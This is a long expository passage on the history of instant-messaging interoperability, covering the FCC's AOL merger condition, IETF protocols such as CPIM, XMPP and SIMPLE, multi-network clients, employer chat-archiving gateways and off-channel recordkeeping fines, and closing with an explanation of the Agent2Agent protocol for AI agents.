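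The FCC replied to BellSouth that people who bought a typewriter or a video recorder usually bought only one and were then stuck with its standard, whereas messaging users could add a second service free. In 2001 the FCC had interpreted the use of several services differently. It had listed the trouble of running several programs, with separate names, passwords and lists of friends, and concluded that people put up with it only because they badly wanted to reach more people. Both readings can be right. People wanted the reach that connecting the networks would have given them, but they could get some of it by installing another program, so they did not have to abandon the smaller networks.

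Faulhaber returned to the case with David Farber, who had also advised the FCC during the merger review. They urged caution, arguing that AOL was declining slowly, that it still had 58.5 percent of the market, and that the market was too new for shares to settle the matter. They thought AOL might still monopolise the new services. They also wanted separate figures for consumers, since network effects matter less to a business that uses messaging mainly among its own staff.

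The FCC replied that the market's slowing growth suggested it was maturing, and that Microsoft and Yahoo were now stable competitors. Faulhaber and Farber conceded that having two such competitors made tipping less likely than in 2001. The FCC said it could not evaluate their claim about the split between businesses and consumers because they had supplied no data.

Faulhaber and Farber's most theoretical argument was that only a company strong enough to tip the market would refuse to connect. The FCC pointed out that Microsoft and Yahoo had not connected with each other either. If they had feared AOL, joining their networks would have been an obvious defence. Their behaviour is hard to reconcile with the theory, because they were of similar size, and in 2001 the FCC had expected companies of similar size to connect.

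Powell, who had become chairman, wrote that events had confirmed his earlier dissent. He argued that even stable market shares would disprove tipping, because in a tipping market the leader grows rapidly and the others decline rapidly. He also noted that neither Microsoft nor Yahoo, the supposed beneficiaries of the condition, had asked the FCC to keep it. Powell and Faulhaber were each defending their own forecasts, but the numbers supported Powell on tipping.

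Michael Copps and Jonathan Adelstein, the two commissioners who dissented in 2003, made a stronger case on dominance. AOL still had more users than all its rivals combined. The 2001 condition required AOL to prove it was no longer dominant, yet the majority rejected the critics' point about business users because the critics lacked data that AOL should have provided. Copps and Adelstein also complained that the majority treated Microsoft's and Yahoo's refusal to connect as a sign of confidence, but would not treat AOL's refusal as strategic.

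The majority had mostly answered a different question, whether the market was tipping. A company can stay dominant for years without the market tipping, and AOL's 58.5 percent share was not far below the share at which the FCC had called it dominant in 2001. The evidence for removing the condition was good if the condition was meant to prevent a monopoly, but much weaker if it was meant to get the networks connected.

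### Competition without connection

The FCC had expected both competition and interoperability. It wrote in 2001 that if Microsoft and Yahoo challenged AOL effectively, AOL would have an incentive to connect its network to others and the condition would not be needed. AOL correctly predicted a market of three large providers, which the FCC had found an unattractive prospect. The market did not tip to AOL, but the three networks remained unconnected.

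In 2003 the FCC still saw "positive momentum" towards connecting the networks, citing the IETF's work, the multi-network client Trillian and a legal settlement that May in which AOL and Microsoft agreed to explore linking theirs. Dana-Renee Lee, a member of the public, had written to the FCC that year to suggest that it require all messaging services to be compatible, but the FCC ruled this beyond the scope of the case. AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo nevertheless kept competing with separate software and networks through the first five years of the century, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Long Battle for an Instant Messaging Standard* (2005). Microsoft and Yahoo linked their networks only later.

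The failure of one forecast made the failure of the other worse for users. If the networks were separate and each person used only one, the chance that two randomly chosen users could write to each other was the sum of the squares of the networks' market shares. That sum was 60 percent in March 2000, when AOL had three quarters of the market. As competition grew, it fell to 43 percent by early 2003.

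## Open messaging standards and programs that joined several networks

While AOL was blocking Microsoft's messenger in 1999, the IETF was already working on a standard that could have let the two companies' users write to each other. A draft charter, *Instant Messaging and Presence Working Group Charter* (1998), stated that the group "will define protocols and data formats" for instant messages and presence (information about who is online). The final charter, on the IETF's *Instant Messaging and Presence Protocol (impp)* page, changed this to "will eventually define" and limited the group's initial task to working out what such a system had to do. The engineers also thought it desirable, but not essential, for the system to work for "entities other than human users".

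### From one protocol to a common format

*Instant Messaging / Presence Protocol Requirements* (Day, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2000), published by the IETF as RFC 2779, set the goal of a single standard protocol. Mark Day worked at Lotus and Sonu Aggarwal at Microsoft. The protocol had to let users in one domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) reach users in another, even if the two domains had never been in contact, and it had to cope with millions of domains. This would make instant messaging as open as email, and much more open than anything AOL had offered. Recipients would still control who could message them, and administrators could block the traffic at their firewalls.

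In the companion document, RFC 2778, *A Model for Presence and Instant Messaging*, Day, Rosenberg and Sugano (2000) supplied a vocabulary for messaging systems. They divided any such system into a presence service, which stores and distributes information about who is available, and a message service, which delivers messages to inboxes. They did not intend the model to make systems interoperable, and warned that an element of it "may not even be a good idea".

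The group never produced a protocol. Its members had three candidates: SIP, a protocol for setting up internet calls; Zephyr, an older messaging system from MIT; and TOC, the simple AIM protocol that AOL had published and then stopped Prodigy from using. Cover Pages (2003), a news site about document standards, reproduced the IETF leadership's explanation that the group could not choose between them even after setting up a nine-member review team. The IETF then let several protocols go ahead separately and asked the group for a way to pass messages between them.

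*Common Profile for Instant Messaging (CPIM)* (Peterson, 2004), published as RFC 3860, describes how services with different protocols can exchange messages through a gateway, an adapter on a server between them. When a user of one service writes to im:fred@example.com on another, the gateway receives the message with its source, its destination, an identifying code and a counter. The counter drops by one at each relay, so a message caught in a loop eventually expires. The gateway passes the content on without altering or inspecting it, so the two users can encrypt it if their programs share a message format. The sender's program then receives a report of success or failure, or a third status if the outcome can never be determined.

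A common format saves work when there are many services. Five services that translate directly between each other's protocols need ten adapters, one for each pair, but only five if each translates to and from a shared format. The format does not oblige services to deliver messages, however. A service that receives a message checks, among other things, whether the sender has permission, and reports a failure if not.

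AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo did not use the format to connect their networks. *Instant messaging and presence*, which Ted Hardie wrote for a 2019 workshop on internet protocols that had not turned out as their designers expected, blames the operators. Several of the largest were "completely uninterested in adopting any new protocols", because their own systems locked users in and kept the benefits of network effects for the operators. Without those users, even a well-designed new protocol would have started with very few people on it.

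Hardie's account puts less weight on the deadlock among engineers than the IETF leadership did in 2003. The deadlock and the operators' refusal were both real obstacles, and Hardie notes that teams working inside the IETF were also reluctant to rely on each other's protocols. But the operators' refusal probably mattered more, because the three big networks kept their own protocols even after the IETF approved a complete open messaging protocol in October 2004. The workshop's participants had seen the same thing elsewhere, and Arkko and Hardie's *Report from the IAB Workshop on Design Expectations vs. Deployment Reality* lists business models that did not favour interoperability among the common reasons why deployments had disappointed the designers.

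### SIMPLE and XMPP

The IETF approved XMPP, the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol, in 2004. Jeremie Miller's Jabber community had developed its basic design, mainly in 1999, and in late 2002 the IETF set up a group to adapt it. Its main rival, SIMPLE, added messaging and presence to SIP. According to *IM Interoperability* (Hicks, 2004), Microsoft and IBM backed SIMPLE in their office products, though in different implementations, while open-source programmers and the company Jabber Inc. supported XMPP.

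SIMPLE offers two ways to send a message. In "page mode", a program puts the text inside a single SIP request, which suits an exchange of one or two messages. In "session mode", it first sets up a session, as it would for a phone call, and the messages then bypass the SIP servers. By 2013 SIMPLE filled more than 30 specifications, so Rosenberg (2013) wrote a guide, *SIMPLE Made Simple*, to explain how they fit together. SIMPLE did use some of the standards group's work, including its formats for messages and presence, although those formats had failed to connect the big networks.

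XMPP works much more like email, because different organisations can run its servers. In *Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP)*, Saint-Andre (2011) gives the example of Juliet, who has an account on the server im.example.com, and Romeo, who has one at example.net.

Juliet's program sends her message, addressed to romeo@example.net, to her own server. Because example.net is not one of its own domains, the server looks up which machine handles messages for it in the domain name system, the internet's public directory, and opens a connection to that machine. The two servers switch to encryption, and Juliet's server presents a digital certificate to prove that it represents its domain, im.example.com. Once Romeo's server accepts the certificate, Juliet's server sends the message, and Romeo's server delivers it to whichever of his devices is online. His reply takes the same route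 in reverse. If the directory has no entry for example.net, or the servers cannot set up a connection, Juliet gets an error message.

Most XMPP servers long relied on a weaker check called dialback. The connecting server sends a key and the name it claims, im.example.com. Romeo's server looks up that name in the public directory, opens its own connection to the machine listed there, and checks the key with that machine. An impostor fails because the directory leads to the real server. Servers had generally required this check since October 2000. Before then, anyone could claim to be any domain.

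Two XMPP servers can fail to connect even when both operators want them to. Saint-Andre (2008), in *XMPP Protocol Flows for Inter-Domain Federation*, worked through six types of server with different certificates and security policies. Of the 36 ways to pair a sending type with a receiving type, 11 end without a connection. For instance, a server that cannot encrypt cannot connect to one that requires encryption. Operators may also refuse to connect, since the standard leaves communication between any two servers "strictly discretionary".

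### One program with several accounts

People could use several networks from one program without waiting for the companies or the IETF to connect them. Hardie calls GAIM, later renamed Pidgin by its developers, the first multi-network client. It started as a program for AIM and then added support for Microsoft's network, Yahoo's and many smaller ones. Trillian was a similar program.

Suppose Juliet uses AIM and Romeo uses MSN Messenger. If the two networks were federated, she would write to him from her AIM account, and AOL's server would pass the message to Microsoft's. With GAIM, she also opens an account on Microsoft's network, and the program logs in to both accounts and shows all her friends together. Her message to Romeo then travels only through Microsoft's servers. Romeo needs no new account or software and may never notice that she uses GAIM, but Juliet needs an account on every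 network where she has friends.

Hardie sees advantages in this arrangement. Messages arrive faster because they pass through one company's servers instead of two. An employee with a work account on Microsoft's network can write to friends on AIM without going through Microsoft, and can keep separate identities for work and friends. The main drawback he mentions is having to keep track of who is on which system.

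Wolverton (2009), in the newspaper column *Interoperability overdue for instant messaging*, complained that Trillian and similar multi-network programs lacked some features of the messaging companies' own software. He could not use Trillian to hold a group chat with one friend on AIM and another on Yahoo, because no server connected the two networks. Nor could he log in to Yahoo through Trillian from his office, although Yahoo's own program worked there. He therefore ran three or four messaging programs at once, which slowed his computer and sometimes crashed it. Multi-network programs also depend on network operators tolerating them, and Datamation reports that AOL clamped down on Trillian as it had on Microsoft.

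Hardie argues that the clients nevertheless worked well enough for reaching friends on other networks that operators felt little pressure from users to adopt the IETF's common formats. This is plausible, because the clients most helped people whose friends were spread across several networks, and those people had the strongest reason to complain.

It is hard to tell how much multi-network clients hurt the effort to set a standard. Only about a fifth of AOL's users had a second messaging service in 2003, so such a client would have been of little use to the rest. AOL's attempts to shut out Trillian also suggest that its managers did not see these programs as a useful defence against a standard. Hardie writes that without the clients the IETF's effort "might have eventually succeeded", but he warns against being too sure of it. The IETF had no way to make operators want to connect, even if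 it could make one way of connecting easier.

### Links by contract

The large networks opened some links by negotiation. After its test with Lotus, AOL told the FCC that turning the limited prototype into a real service would take a lot more time and money, and it preferred to license access to AIM. Apple was one licensee, and its iChat program gave Mac users access to AOL's network from 2002.

AOL and Microsoft agreed in 2003 to explore connecting their instant-messaging networks, but Datamation found that they had planned little beyond a couple of meetings. David Gurle, a former Microsoft manager who had moved to Reuters, thought the big networks were right to fear losing users if they connected. Mobile phone companies had lost many customers to each other after their networks became compatible.

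The 2004 agreement on Microsoft's office chat server was easier to reach because there was licence revenue to share. Royal Farros, who ran a messaging company, compared the payments to the fees telephone companies charge for carrying each other's calls. The link covered presence and one-to-one messages but not group chats. The analyst Sara Radicati said email had gone through the same stage, when closed services such as MCI Mail and CompuServe made individual deals before common standards replaced them. She expected messaging users to demand a common protocol too.

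In October 2005 Microsoft and Yahoo announced that they would connect their consumer networks. Directions on Microsoft reported in *MSN, Yahoo to Link IM Systems* (2005) that customers had long asked for this, and that the companies hoped to compete better with AOL and hold off newcomers such as Google and Skype. Voice calls would not work across the link at first. The companies planned to open the link in the spring of 2006 but opened it that July. It connected the two companies' servers, so users could keep their existing accounts and add friends from the other network, but it did not include any other company.

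Economic theory predicts such a link when two smaller networks of similar size face a larger one. The link also helped users noticeably. If everyone used only one network, then at the market shares of early 2003 it would have raised the proportion of random pairs of users who could reach each other from 43 to 51 percent. The theory does not explain why the companies waited until 2005. The arrival of Google and Skype may have changed their minds.

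In December 2005 Google agreed to pay $1 billion for 5 percent of AOL, and the deal was to let users of AIM and Google Talk, Google's new messenger, message each other. Two years later Google let people sign in to AIM from the chat window in Gmail, but they still needed an AIM account, so Gmail was only another multi-network client. Wolverton was still running AIM and Google Talk side by side in October 2009. The two networks did not exchange messages directly until 2011.

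Wolverton said that messaging was in some ways more fragmented than ever. Skype had millions of users but no connection to the older networks, and Facebook had added a chat service that could not exchange messages with Yahoo's. Brad Garlinghouse, who had led Yahoo's side of the Microsoft deal before moving to AOL, told him that the obstacle was corporate rather than technical, because each large company wanted the others to adopt its solution.

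### Google joins the open network and leaves it

Google Talk gave XMPP its best chance of letting people on different instant-messaging services write to each other, as email users can. Google Talk had used XMPP since its launch in August 2005, and in January 2006 Google let outside XMPP servers connect to it. A student with an account on a university's server could then write to a friend on Gmail without needing a Google account or a contract with Google.

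Small operators gained a great deal because they could now reach everyone on Google Talk. Google's users gained much less, because Microsoft and Yahoo did not join and most other XMPP servers were small. Google had less to gain than the networks connecting to it, as AOL did when Microsoft tried to connect to AIM, but Google had invited the others in.

Google also received spam from outside servers, and in early 2013 it began to reject their contact requests, which it explained as a measure against spammers. Dialback could confirm that a message came from the server it claimed, but not that the server's owner was honest. AOL had correctly warned the FCC in 2000 that open messaging would attract spam, as email had. Arkko and Hardie write that email's designers had expected many independent providers with little need to coordinate. Defending against spam takes coordination and is easier for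 large companies, so it helped to concentrate email among fewer providers.

In May 2013 Google introduced Hangouts as the successor to Google Talk, without federation. Google said that XMPP did not suit the features it wanted, such as group video calls and conversations synced across phones and computers, and that few other large companies had chosen to federate. The same week Larry Page, Google's chief executive, complained that Microsoft was taking advantage of Google's openness. Microsoft had just let users of its Outlook.com mail service chat with friends on Google Talk, but had not given Google's users the same access to its own network.

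The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people who had chosen another provider would now need a Google account to talk to friends on Hangouts. Federation had let them choose a provider they trusted with their messages and still message those friends.

Google's argument about features is only partly convincing. XMPP's designers meant others to extend it, and Google had helped to write an extension for voice calls. But a new feature works between two servers only when both operators have installed it, so Google would have had to wait for other operators or offer some features only among its own users. The lack of large partners is a better explanation. Google bore the burdens of federation, including spam, while most of the benefit went to people outside Google. Still, Google did not have to cut them off. It could have kept plain text messages open and reserved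 the new features for Hangouts.

Google's connection to other XMPP servers ended over several years. People who stayed on the old Google Talk could still exchange messages with those servers, but Google had never added encryption to the connections. In May 2014 many XMPP operators began to require it, which cut Google off from their servers in the way Saint-Andre's comparison of server types had shown. Google ended the remaining federation in June 2017. Other operators kept their servers connected to each other, but without Google their users could reach far fewer people.

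### The old networks close

Microsoft and Yahoo also shut the link between their networks in December 2012. Microsoft had bought Skype in 2011. In April 2013 it moved the users of its own messenger, by then called Windows Live Messenger, to Skype everywhere except mainland China, where the old service lasted until October 2014. Skype closed in May 2025.

AOL closed AIM on 15 December 2017, and Yahoo Messenger closed on 17 July 2018. ICQ lasted longest, until 26 June 2024. AOL had sold it in 2010 to the Russian investment group behind Mail.ru, whose successor, VK, shut it down and suggested that users move to VK's own messenger.

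People had already left for services designed for phones, such as WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger, WeChat and Apple's iMessage. AOL's directory of names and online friends, which the FCC had considered hard to copy, did little to keep them. WhatsApp used phone numbers as addresses and searched the phone's contact list for people who had already joined, so newcomers did not need to rebuild their lists of friends by hand. They could also keep AIM on their computers while they tried WhatsApp. AOL's refusal to connect with other networks had protected it from similar messengers, but not from a service that could get its directory from another source.

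The newer services were also closed, even when they used an open protocol. WhatsApp built its system on ejabberd, an open-source XMPP server, and adapted the protocol for mobile phones. It did not let other operators' servers connect, and it opened its network to other messengers only when European law required it.

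## Monitoring instant messages at work

Many people chatted at work on the networks that AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo kept separate. eWeek's *Picking Up the IM Pieces* (2004) cited a Radicati Group estimate that 85 percent of North American companies used some form of instant messaging. Employers who wanted a record of these chats had to build or buy tools for networks they did not run. Their experience tests the third prediction, that outsiders will need separate tools for each network and will depend on each operator's consent.

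### The duty to keep messages

Brokers in the United States had a legal reason to monitor chat. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires a broker to keep all communications about its "business as such" for at least three years, and within easy reach for the first two. NASD, the brokers' self-regulatory body, told its members in *Instant Messaging* (2003) that this duty covered chat.

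Some brokerage firms had kept no records of their staff's instant messages, reasoning that these were less formal than email. NASD replied that a message's content and audience determined how a firm had to treat it. Firms had to supervise chat as they supervised email, and a firm that could not do so had to forbid its staff to chat with customers. Many firms had already banned chat because the consumer programs came with no tools for monitoring or archiving. NASD also repeated a 1998 warning that firms should not let staff write to customers from home computers or through outside systems that the firm could not monitor.

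Other employers worried about leaks and malware. An employee could send a confidential file or receive a virus over AIM without it passing through the software that checked the company's email. FaceTime Communications (2008) advertised software that searched messages and files on AIM, Yahoo, Google Talk and MSN for sensitive information.

### How a gateway read the traffic

FaceTime's main competitors were IMlogic and Akonix, and all three sold gateways that handled several networks. Akonix's patent application *Systems and methods for implementing protocol enforcement rules* explains one design in detail.

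Suppose a trader at a bank opens AIM and writes to a client. Software beside the bank's firewall examines a copy of every packet of data entering or leaving the building. It compares each packet with "protocol definition files", which list the signs of each kind of traffic, such as the port (the number that identifies which program the data is for) or a string of characters like "?ymessage=". When the software finds a match, it can cut the connection or require the trader's program to go through the gateway.

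The gateway picks out the text of the message and stores it in a log. A company database links screen names to employees, so the bank can tell which trader wrote the message. The system can also send the log to the bank's email archive.

To extract the text, the gateway had to find where it began, and the networks published little about that. In the IBM report *A Taxonomy of Internet Instant Messaging and Chat Protocols*, Jennings, Nahum and colleagues (2004) described the formats as far as they could determine them. Each AIM packet began with six bytes containing a start mark, a channel, a sequence number and the length of what followed. Yahoo's packets began with the letters YMSG and carried their contents as a list of numbered fields. Microsoft used lines of readable text that began with three-letter commands. Code for reading one format therefore could not read the other two, as we would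 expect from the third prediction.

The chat programs were also hard to detect. If a firewall blocked their usual route, all three could send their messages inside ordinary web traffic, which most companies let through. Akonix's software could examine suspicious web traffic more closely. Firewall makers added similar checks, and Cisco's *Application Firewall—Instant Message Traffic Enforcement* describes how an administrator could permit text chat on a network but restrict file transfers.

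### When a network changed its protocol

Akonix complained that companies often changed their messaging protocols faster than anyone could deploy new tools to recognise them. Yahoo and Microsoft both made such changes in the autumn of 2003. Yahoo required its users to upgrade by 24 September, and BetaNews' *Yahoo! Messenger Upgrade Cuts Off Outsiders* (2003) reported that the change was a measure against spammers. The makers of Trillian and of Fire, another multi-network client, issued patches before the deadline, but Datamation found that users still could not connect and got messages saying their passwords were wrong. Microsoft set a deadline of 15 October and promised better security. Directions on Microsoft's *Messenger Update Required* (2003) warned that the change would block Trillian from Microsoft's network too.

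Trillian had to imitate Yahoo's program well enough to log in, but a gateway did not, because the employee behind it was running Yahoo's own program. When Yahoo changed its protocol, the gateway only had to parse the new format. But its failures could be harder to notice. A Trillian user knew at once that something was wrong, whereas a gateway that no longer recognised Yahoo's traffic might let it through without recording it. Akonix designed its software to download new definition files from a server, so that customers would not have to wait for a new version of the product.

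The networks' consent mattered less than the third prediction implies. IMlogic and FaceTime had agreements with the networks, but Akonix had no formal relationship with Microsoft or Yahoo, according to Internet News' *AOL Looking to Monetize Third-Party IM Gateways* (2003). Its rivals told customers that this made its product unauthorised and probably less reliable, which Akonix dismissed as scare tactics. Akonix was still selling gateways two years later. The networks had little reason to block gateways, since a bank that could archive AIM messages could let its traders keep using AIM. Gateways didn't threaten to take AOL's users away, as Microsoft's messenger had.

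### The networks' own business products

The networks also tried to sell monitoring themselves. AOL's AIM Enterprise Gateway ran largely on FaceTime's technology and logged only AIM. Microsoft's product, announced in *Business-to-Customer IM Solution Planned* (Directions on Microsoft, 2002), came with software from IMlogic or FaceTime. Yahoo sold a business edition of its messenger. In June 2003, AOL also began certifying other companies' gateways on undisclosed business terms, and IMlogic was the first to sign up.

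Glen Vondrick, FaceTime's chief executive, predicted that customers would prefer a gateway for several networks to a gateway for one if the prices were similar. FTN Financial, a Memphis firm with 250 people using instant messaging, made that choice. It licensed IMlogic's software instead of anything from AOL, Microsoft or Yahoo because its staff and customers used a variety of chat programs. "We really couldn't lock into one platform," said Tommy Wright, who managed its software development.

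In June 2004 Yahoo stopped selling its business edition. Three days later AOL dropped its gateway and said it would move customers to IMlogic. AOL had claimed only 150 customers for its business messaging product, according to CRN's *Yahoo Yanks Enterprise Instant Messaging*. Microsoft kept its product for the time being and planned to tie it more closely to its office chat server.

The independent companies thus monitored the networks better than the operators did. Tech Monitor noted that gateways from IMlogic and FaceTime could handle almost every messaging system but could not legally let users of different networks talk to each other.

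### The worm at Reuters, April 2005

Reuters, the news and financial data company, ran a private messaging network for its staff and financial clients, based on Microsoft's messaging software. The network had about 60,000 users, including 16,000 Reuters employees, according to *Reuters Suspends IM Service Due to Kelvir Worm* (Hicks, 2005). On 14 April 2005, a variant of the Kelvir worm began to spread on the network.

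Users received a message that seemed to come from a colleague or friend and contained a link. CRN's *Reuters Puts IM Back Online* quotes a Reuters executive as saying that the worm infected only users who clicked the link and then downloaded a program from the website. The worm then sent the same message to everyone in the user's contact list. Francis deSouza, IMlogic's chief executive, said the flood of messages had slowed the network for everyone else.

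Reuters (2005) reported that it first detected the worm early that morning and suspended the service five hours later. WatersTechnology's *Reuters Cuts Off IM in Worm Scare* puts the shutdown at 10:11am London time, more than an hour and a half after Microsoft warned of the risk. Service returned at 7am on Friday, nearly 21 hours later, with a filter against the worm. By then the website that distributed the worm was also offline.

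Reuters never gave an exact count of infections. Hicks (2005), in *Reuters Squashes Worm, Restores IM*, reported that a "handful" of customers had been affected, and CRN's executive said about 100 users had called in. Another spokesman told Rohde (2005), in *Reuters shuts down system to fight Kelvir IM worm*, that nobody had reported an infection. Accounts also differ on how the worm got in. The spokesman blamed a customer's internet portal, while deSouza thought it could have arrived by email.

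Reuters said most customers had escaped because they ran compliance, firewall and anti-virus software, which would have stopped the download. The company had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because anti-virus companies already had fixes for Kelvir. The latest version of Reuters' own program was also immune, but fewer than half of its users had installed it, even though Reuters had offered it free since October. The worm therefore spread because some customers lacked protection that others already had and the network let it travel between them, not because the format was unfamiliar or the worm unknown.

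Reuters could have prevented the attack by disabling links in messages, but traders and analysts used the links to share research. Reuters was also testing connections to AIM and MSN Messenger. AOL said it did not expect the worm to spread to AIM because its connection with Reuters was not yet fully deployed, and Microsoft said the worm had not affected its customers.

### Whether closed networks control abuse better

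The Reuters shutdown illustrates an advantage of having one operator. Reuters could stop every message on its network and add a filter for everyone, which nobody could do for email. John Levine, who has written software to help people set up their own mail servers, made the general case on an internet history mailing list. Levine (2026), in *deterioration of email*, argues that spam is easier to control on a closed system, whose operator can see all the users and eject those who misbehave, and that a system that must connect to anyone who asks is likely to have email's problems. Finnigan (2026), in *deterioration of email*, replied that the US telephone network lost accountability in the same way once anyone could connect anything to it.

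Jennings and colleagues found that AOL's servers warned AIM users who sent messages too fast, then discarded their messages and could finally disconnect them. Yahoo limited users to three messages a second, but its own program seemed to enforce the limit, so a spammer could get round it with an outside program. This lends some support to Yahoo's reason for cutting off such programs in 2003, although Yahoo could presumably have enforced the limit on its servers, as AOL did, without shutting out Trillian's ordinary users.

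Levine's argument works best against spammers, who open accounts to abuse them. A worm uses the accounts of real people whose friends trust them, so ejecting those people would punish the victims. Kelvir mainly affected MSN Messenger, even though Microsoft could see every account there. Levine does not conclude that networks should be closed, and in the same message he calls email the internet's great success in federation. He says people can still set up a small server and exchange mail with Google and everyone else.

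### Three causes of missing records

Operators could remove spammers, but that did not give a bank a copy of its traders' messages. A bank could fail to capture those messages for three reasons, each with a different remedy: its gateway did not support the format, the messages were encrypted, or staff used a channel that nobody at the bank was monitoring.

A message in an unknown format passes through the gateway, but the gateway cannot interpret it. Better software solves the problem until the format next changes, and a published specification would solve it more cheaply. It is hard to say how many messages firms lost this way, because a gateway does not record which messages it failed to recognise.

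A gateway cannot read encrypted messages, even if it knows their format perfectly. AOL began testing an encrypted version of AIM in June 2003. Users obtained digital certificates from AOL, and their programs used the matching keys to encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient could read them. A bank could block encrypted chats or record them on the trader's computer, where the text was readable. Encryption probably affected few firms at the time, since the feature was optional and Jennings and colleagues found nothing like it on Yahoo's or Microsoft's network.

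When a trader writes to a client on WhatsApp from a personal phone, the message never reaches the bank's gateway. The bank has no copy to decrypt, so WhatsApp's encryption makes little difference. The bank can require staff to use a channel it archives, and then has to make sure they do.

### Penalties for unrecorded messages

This last cause was by far the most expensive. Regulators call such messages "off-channel communications". JPMorgan paid $200 million over them in December 2021. ThinkAdvisor (2022) reported that in September 2022, 16 firms agreed to pay the SEC $1.1 billion, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, fined 11 institutions another $710 million. The SEC found that the firms had failed to keep the great majority of these messages. According to an SEC statement carried by Finextra, supervisors and senior managers at a later group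 of 26 firms had also been sending them. Compliance Week put the two agencies' combined penalties at nearly $3.6 billion.

The third prediction does not cover this problem, because it is about tools failing at the boundary of a closed network. Even if WhatsApp had published its full protocol, the banks would still have had no record of what their staff sent from personal phones. The size of the fines shows that a firm could buy good monitoring software and still miss a great deal of its business correspondence. It does not prove that most of the unrecorded messages were sent from personal phones, since regulators had little reason to fine a firm whose gateway had briefly failed to read Yahoo's new format.

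The SEC has since changed its view of these cases. In January 2025 it settled with 12 more firms for $63 million (Global Relay, *New year, same SEC as 12 firms hit with $63 million*). *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements*, by Cook and Ruppert, describes the terms as much lighter than before, and says that the SEC refused requests for the same treatment from firms that had settled earlier. In April 2026, under new leadership, the SEC (2026) counted 95 off-channel actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal 2022. It said these cases had identified no direct harm to investors and called them a misallocation of resources.

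That criticism is weaker than it sounds, because harm is harder to identify when the messages that might reveal it are missing. The SEC had argued earlier that such gaps deprived its investigators of evidence. Still, the new priorities have visibly reduced penalties. In November, the SEC (2026) reported $343 million in civil penalties for all offences in fiscal 2026. By Global Relay's count, off-channel cases alone had brought in about $600 million in 2024.

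The duty to keep records remains. In March 2026, Choe and Patrone (2026) described a case against Arete Wealth Management in which a federal judge refused to dismiss the off-channel claims because "as of now, the rules say what they say". FINRA, NASD's successor, also still enforces the duty. Sullivan (2026), in *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not*, notes that FINRA's examiners still find firms that fail to detect business on unapproved platforms. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the chief executive and senior staff of Velox Clearing did business with clients over WeChat, and that the firm kept none of the more than 10,000 messages. Its compliance staff had raised the problem, but nobody acted. FINRA imposed sanctions of $1.3 million in June 2025, and the SEC added $500,000.

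Brokers want a narrower record-keeping duty, and their trade association, SIFMA, has asked the SEC to clarify which communications they must keep and to protect firms that take specified steps to comply. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC had scheduled two record-keeping proposals for October, one of which would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such".

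## The Agent2Agent protocol: how it works and who uses it

AI agents have had a public format almost from the start, whereas employers' instant-messaging gateways had to decode formats that AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo kept mostly private and changed at will. Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and donated it two months later. Since August 2026 it has been managed by the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that also manages MCP, the protocol for connecting agents to tools.

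### One task from card to result

The traveller in the earlier example wants to move her Oslo flight from Friday to Saturday for at most 80 euros extra. Her travel program has to hand the job to the airline's agent, which another company built. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers (Ghumare, 2026), reduces the protocol to four kinds of object: the Agent Card, the message, the task, and the artifact, which is whatever the task produces.

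The travel program starts by fetching the airline's Agent Card, the machine-readable file in which an A2A agent states what it does and how to reach it. Unless someone has configured another source, it looks on the airline's website for a file named agent-card.json in a folder named .well-known. The card of an invented airline might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Example Air rebooking agent",
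  "description": "Changes the date or time of an existing booking.",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://agents.air.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "partnerLogin": { "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" } }
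  },
  "securityRequirements": [
    { "schemes": { "partnerLogin": { "list": [] } } }
  ],
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain", "application/pdf"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "rebook",
      "name": "Rebook a flight",
      "description": "Finds seats on another date and issues a new ticket.",
      "tags": ["flights", "rebooking"],
      "examples": ["Move my booking to Saturday, at most 80 euros extra"]
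    }
  ]
}
```

The name, description and skills are in ordinary English, and the travel program's language model reads them to judge whether this agent suits the job. Conventional software reads the rest. The airline gives the address, the transport and the version of A2A that its agent uses under "supportedInterfaces". Google Cloud requires an encrypted web address there for any agent in real use. An airline can list several interfaces in order of preference, and the travel program uses the first one it can handle. The two security entries require callers to present a token, a kind of temporary password. Other agents accept an API key or a login through another company, and some require no credentials, because A2A makes login optional.

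The travel program now sends its message with the token and a header giving the protocol version. The airline's agent can reply at once, for instance to say that it doesn't handle group bookings. For longer work, the agent opens a task and returns the task's ID. By default, the program's call then stays open until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare considers this sensible for an answer that takes five seconds but a bad idea for research that takes twenty minutes. For long jobs, the program can ask for an immediate return and check back at intervals, or receive updates over an open connection. Some agents will also send updates to a web address that the program supplies, but Example Air has switched that feature off on its card.

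The task starts as "submitted" and moves to "working". If the agent finds a direct evening flight and a morning flight with a stop, it sets the task to "input required", and work stops until the travel program answers with a choice. The agent then needs proof that the traveller agrees to the charge, so it sets the task to "authorisation required". CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026) explains that the travel program has to get that proof outside A2A. It might do this by sending the traveller to the airline's own login page.

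A task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If it is completed, the travel program receives the new ticket as an artifact. A finished task accepts no more messages, so if the traveller then decides to fly on Sunday instead, the program must open a second task. It can give both tasks the same context number so that the airline's agent treats them as one conversation.

### What A2A leaves out

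The travel program found the card because it already knew the airline's website. A2A has no directory where the program could look up every agent that rebooks flights to Oslo. Companies may set up registries of cards, but *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the specification defines no standard way to query them. A program written to search one registry may therefore be unable to search another.

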